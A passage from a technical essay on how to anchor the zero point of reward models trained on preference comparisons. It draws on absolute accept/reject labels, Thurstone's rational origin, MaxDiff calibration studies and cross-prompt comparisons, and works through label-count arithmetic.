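| B | 33.1% | 12.2% | 54.7% |

Among raters who choose a response, the split is the same on both prompts, so only the rejections show the difference between A and B.

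Rho and Lee let the threshold for an acceptable response vary with the prompt, because a factual question may call for more precision than a creative one, and they never estimate it separately. A score of zero then means "just acceptable for this prompt". That is the right zero for deciding whether to show a user an answer or pass the question to a person. A developer can't use the scores to find which prompts have the better responses, because a mediocre answer to an undemanding prompt can outscore a good answer to a demanding one.

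A test of the method used a small language model that wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The simulated rater added random noise to the classifier's scores and to an outside option fixed at zero, so every prompt had the same threshold. The trained reward model then picked the highest-scoring draft for each prompt. It approved 104 reviews that the classifier rated unacceptable when there was one draft per prompt, and 210 when there were 32, because the highest of many scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

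Rho and Lee then raised the cutoff as the number of drafts grew, to 0.60 after 16 drafts and 0.75 after 32. False approvals fell to 63, and the average true score of the selected reviews fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That small drop understates the loss, because the reported rise in precision from 88.0 to 94.3 percent implies that the system also approved about a third fewer acceptable reviews.

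Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data before training when rejections are far more or less common than choices, because rebalancing moves the zero point. Discarding half of the rejections at random, for example, raises every score by log 2, or about 0.69.

Discarding all absolute labels removes the zero point. Wang and colleagues did this when they excluded the "Neither response is valid" labels from HelpSteer2-Preference. Fewer than 10 percent of samples had under three useful annotations, and skipped tasks account for some of those, so the excluded labels were probably scarce.

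### How stable is a threshold?

Market researchers have more experience with this problem. In best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, people pick the best and worst of a few items at a time. Their choices rank the items but don't show whether they would buy any of them. *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity* (Schramm and Lichters, 2024) compared two ways of adding a purchase threshold, using 448 people and 16 PlayStation 5 games. In the direct method, people say at the end whether each game is worth buying. In the indirect method, they say after every set of four whether all, some or none of those games are worth buying.

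The two methods predicted people's later choices about equally well, but they put the threshold in different places. When Schramm and Lichters converted the scores into choice probabilities and ranked "buy nothing" among the games, it came first or second with the indirect method and fifth or thirteenth with the direct one. About 70 percent of the people in the indirect groups contradicted themselves, calling a game worth buying in one question and not worth buying in another.

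It also mattered whether the answers had real consequences. Some participants knew that their answers could determine which game they received and paid for out of their winnings. Models fitted to these answers wrongly predicted a purchase in 10 percent of test choices, compared with 22 percent for models fitted to hypothetical answers. Like the participants who answered hypothetically, annotators who judge a language model's responses usually have nothing at stake, so they may accept responses that a user with a real problem would not.

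A threshold causes harm when it varies with the prompt, which can happen if annotators get different instructions for coding tasks and chat. A threshold that is too low by the same amount on every prompt only shifts τ.

Psychologists looked for a zero that does not depend on anyone's idea of "acceptable". Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, a lecture from 1952, described an experiment in which several hundred people chose among possible birthday presents. Some questions offered two presents together against a third. Suppose that comparisons give presents A and B the scores s_A and s_B and the pair of them s_AB, all too high by the same unknown constant c. If the true values add up, then

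c = s_A + s_B − s_AB.

Suppose two presents score 7 and 8 separately and 12 together, and each score includes the same unknown constant c. If the pair is worth the sum of the two presents, c is 7 + 8 − 12 = 3, and the presents are worth 4 and 5. Zero is now the value of receiving nothing. Thurstone and Jones published the completed work on this method in 1957 under the name "rational origin".

The method fails to the extent that values aren't additive. If a second present is worth one unit less to someone who already has the first, s_AB is 11 and the estimate of c is one unit too high. *Measurement of Subjective Values* (Gulliksen, 1955) used food preferences to test four rules for combining values. A rule with diminishing returns fitted best, though not markedly better than simple addition. *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons* (Shuford, Jones and Bock,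 1960) measured four of the presents again through choices between lotteries and found the same zero and unit. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) presented three methods that may locate the zero of a scale built from comparative judgments.

The addition rule is of little use for reward models, because two answers to one question don't combine like two presents. A natural zero carries over better. Health economists use one when they value states of health on a scale from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. For a language model, the zero is no response at all, and a rater could say whether a user would be better off with the response or without it.

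### The price of noise

A yes-or-no label carries little information. If a rater accepts a response with probability p, one label contributes p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, of statistical information about the prompt's offset. Information from independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated offset is one divided by the square root of the total. With n labels, the standard error is therefore at least 2/√n, so reaching 0.25 for a single prompt takes at least 64 labels.

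| Distance of the response from the threshold | Raters accept (or reject) it | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 82 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 153 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 355 |

The labels can be for different responses to the prompt, as long as comparisons have measured the gaps between those responses. They must be independent, so 64 labels from one person with unusual standards would not be enough.

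HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, so fixing each prompt's offset separately with 64 labels would take about 684,000 labels, more than ten times the number of annotations in the final dataset. A rough ordering takes far fewer labels. In the running example, nine labels on A's worse response and nine on B's better one are enough to make A's estimated two-unit advantage twice its standard error.

The same formula applies to an outside option, with p as the probability of rejecting everything. A label reserved for hopeless cases is inefficient because raters would seldom use it, and an answer to a question that splits them evenly gives many times more information. With a threshold of −1, raters would reject both responses 1.3 percent of the time on A and 9.0 percent on B, and a standard error of 0.25 would take about 1,230 labels on A and 200 on B.

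A finer scale would lower the minimum only from 64 labels to 48, even if raters could report the quality they perceive to any number of decimals. With the same logistic noise, each report would carry 1/3 of a unit of information instead of 1/4. The gain is much larger for responses far from the threshold, because an exact report is equally informative at any level of quality.

### Predicting the offset from the prompt

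A reward model can predict each prompt's offset from features such as topic and difficulty, learning from accept-or-reject labels across the whole dataset instead of estimating each offset separately. If the offset is a weighted sum of k features, n labels near the threshold give the predicted offsets an average variance of about 4k/n. An average standard error of 0.25 then takes 64 labels per feature instead of 64 per prompt. With 100 features, that is 6,400 labels, fewer than one per prompt in HelpSteer2.

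The saving depends on the features accounting for the offsets. If prompts A and B have the same features, the model gives them the same offset. It averages their labels and places A's responses one unit too low and B's one unit too high. More labels on similar prompts make the estimate of the shared offset more precise but don't correct these errors.

A compromise is to start from the prediction and correct it with the prompt's own labels. How many labels this saves depends on how far the true offsets typically lie from their predictions:

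| Typical error of the prediction | Further labels needed per prompt to bring the error down to 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 60 |

These figures assume normally distributed errors and labels near the threshold. A prediction saves few labels unless it is nearly good enough by itself, so the developer needs to know how good it is. Collecting many labels on each of a small set of prompts would show that, and would be a better use of the budget than adding one more label to every prompt.

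### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters can also compare responses to different prompts. In the running example, they would prefer A's worse response to B's better one with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. Together with the score gaps within each prompt, this probability fixes all four scores up to one shared constant. Linking n prompts requires at least n − 1 such comparisons, and n − 1 are enough if they link all the prompts together and have no noise. HelpSteer2 would need at least 10,680. If a developer drew the pairs at random, linking all the prompts would be expected to take about 49,500 comparisons, because some prompts would stay unlinked for a long time.

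Noise increases the number of comparisons needed here as well, since each comparison also carries at most 1/4 of a unit of information. The error also depends on how the links are arranged. In a chain of prompts with 64 comparisons per link, each step has a standard error of at least 0.25, so the standard error after 100 steps is at least 2.5. Linking prompts at random avoids such long chains and takes about 32 comparisons per prompt to reach a standard error of 0.25 relative to the average offset. That is half the number of accept-or-reject labels needed, because each comparison gives information about two offsets. But the rater has to read two prompts and two responses for each comparison.

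A third layout compares every prompt with one fixed response to one fixed prompt. That response then plays the part of the threshold τ, and the arithmetic is the same as for accept-or-reject labels. (A reference response to the same prompt, by contrast, leaves the prompts unconnected.)

All this assumes that "better" means the same thing across prompts. A rater choosing between a good limerick and a fair answer about tax law may well judge each by how well it answers its own prompt. A and B could then look equally good, as they could with ratings. Links beyond the minimum allow a partial check, because the differences around any closed loop of prompts should sum to zero. This check can reveal raters who change their standard depending on what they are comparing, but not raters who are always lenient toward the same prompt.

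Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses across prompts also makes the labels more accurate. Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, random pairs from different prompts have larger gaps in quality on average and raters judge them correctly more often. In the running example, raters are right 73 percent of the time within a prompt and 86 percent across prompts.

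Easy comparisons also give less information about the size of a gap, so greater accuracy does not help by itself, but it does help when the model shares parameters between prompts. For the simple network that scores responses as r = w·q + b, a comparison across prompts A and B gives on average 1.8 times as much information about w as a comparison within either prompt, because the responses differ more in quality.

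Sun and colleagues tested this with six language models and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. In place of the raters, they used an existing reward model with added noise to label 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of 500 responses, those trained on pairs from different prompts picked better ones than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the researchers gave each prompt two responses of middling quality, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

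The test does not answer the main question of whether the prompt offsets were right, because picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt does not depend on that prompt's offset. The simulated rater was also built to score responses to all prompts on the same scale. People may find it harder to compare responses to different prompts, or refuse to take such comparisons seriously.

### A test with a known answer

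An experiment with survey respondents comes closer to testing the offsets themselves. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, first asked 150 Democratic-leaning Americans to judge 30 political goals by best–worst scaling, which put all 30 on one scale. Orme then split the list into the 15 most popular and the 15 least popular goals, and showed each new respondent only one half. The two halves are like two prompts, since none of them compared a goal in one half with a goal in the other. The experiment tested whether a few extra answers could restore the original scale.

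In the first method, people rated five of their 15 goals from 1 ("extremely bad") to 5 ("extremely good"), and the step between 3 and 4 served as a common threshold. In the second, people first wrote down the two best and two worst goals they could think of, then rated those as well as the five. In the third, people made eight direct comparisons between the goals they had written down and goals from the list.

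| Extra questions | Respondents (worst half, best half) | R² with the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | 115, 96 | 0.70 |
| Five ratings, after rating their own examples | 96, 86 | 0.83 |
| Eight comparisons with their own examples | 80, 76 | 0.91 |

The highest R² one could expect was about 0.96, the average agreement between random halves of the first group of respondents.

The ratings did worst because people adjusted them to the list in front of them. People gave their favorite goal almost the same average rating whether they saw only unpopular goals (3.99) or only popular ones (3.98). The difference was clear in the comparisons, where 70 percent of people with the unpopular list preferred their own best example to the list's winner, against 25 percent of those with the popular list. This is direct evidence for the worry that annotators who see two responses to a prompt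 side by side grade them partly against each other.

The links in the third method were goals that people supplied themselves, which may not be equally good for everyone. Orme reports a colleague's objection that the tallest tree in sight is not the same height in Seattle as in Waco, Texas. In a second study, about 600 Canadians answered questions about the economy. The method used three examples and six comparisons, and R² was 0.85.

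Eight questions per person also added up to a large total. The 156 respondents made 1,248 linking comparisons to place just two groups of items relative to each other. A preference dataset has thousands of such groups, so collecting this many links for each would be impractical, and linking them would have to rely on shared features.

### A few ratings among many comparisons

Researchers who measure image quality often have ratings for some images and comparisons for others. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) combines the two by assuming that an image's average rating is a linear function of the quality inferred from comparisons. It estimates the quality values and the function's parameters together, with separate parameters for each dataset because studies use different scales and procedures.

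The equivalent for a reward model would be

z = a·r(x,y) + b + noise,

where z is a rating, and a and b are constants for the whole dataset. The comparisons determine the gaps, and a rating on any one response to a prompt is evidence about the offset. The method adds only two parameters besides the noise, and it lets a developer rate a fraction of the responses. It stops working if b has to vary by prompt, for then every rating merely measures its own prompt's b.

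*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) reverses the order. Its raters first judge how much worse each processed image looks than the original, on a scale from 0 to −3, and then compare only images whose ratings were too close to separate. The analysis includes the original as an additional item, which anchors each scene's scale. Few language model prompts come with an equivalent reference response, one that by definition marks the same level of quality for every prompt.
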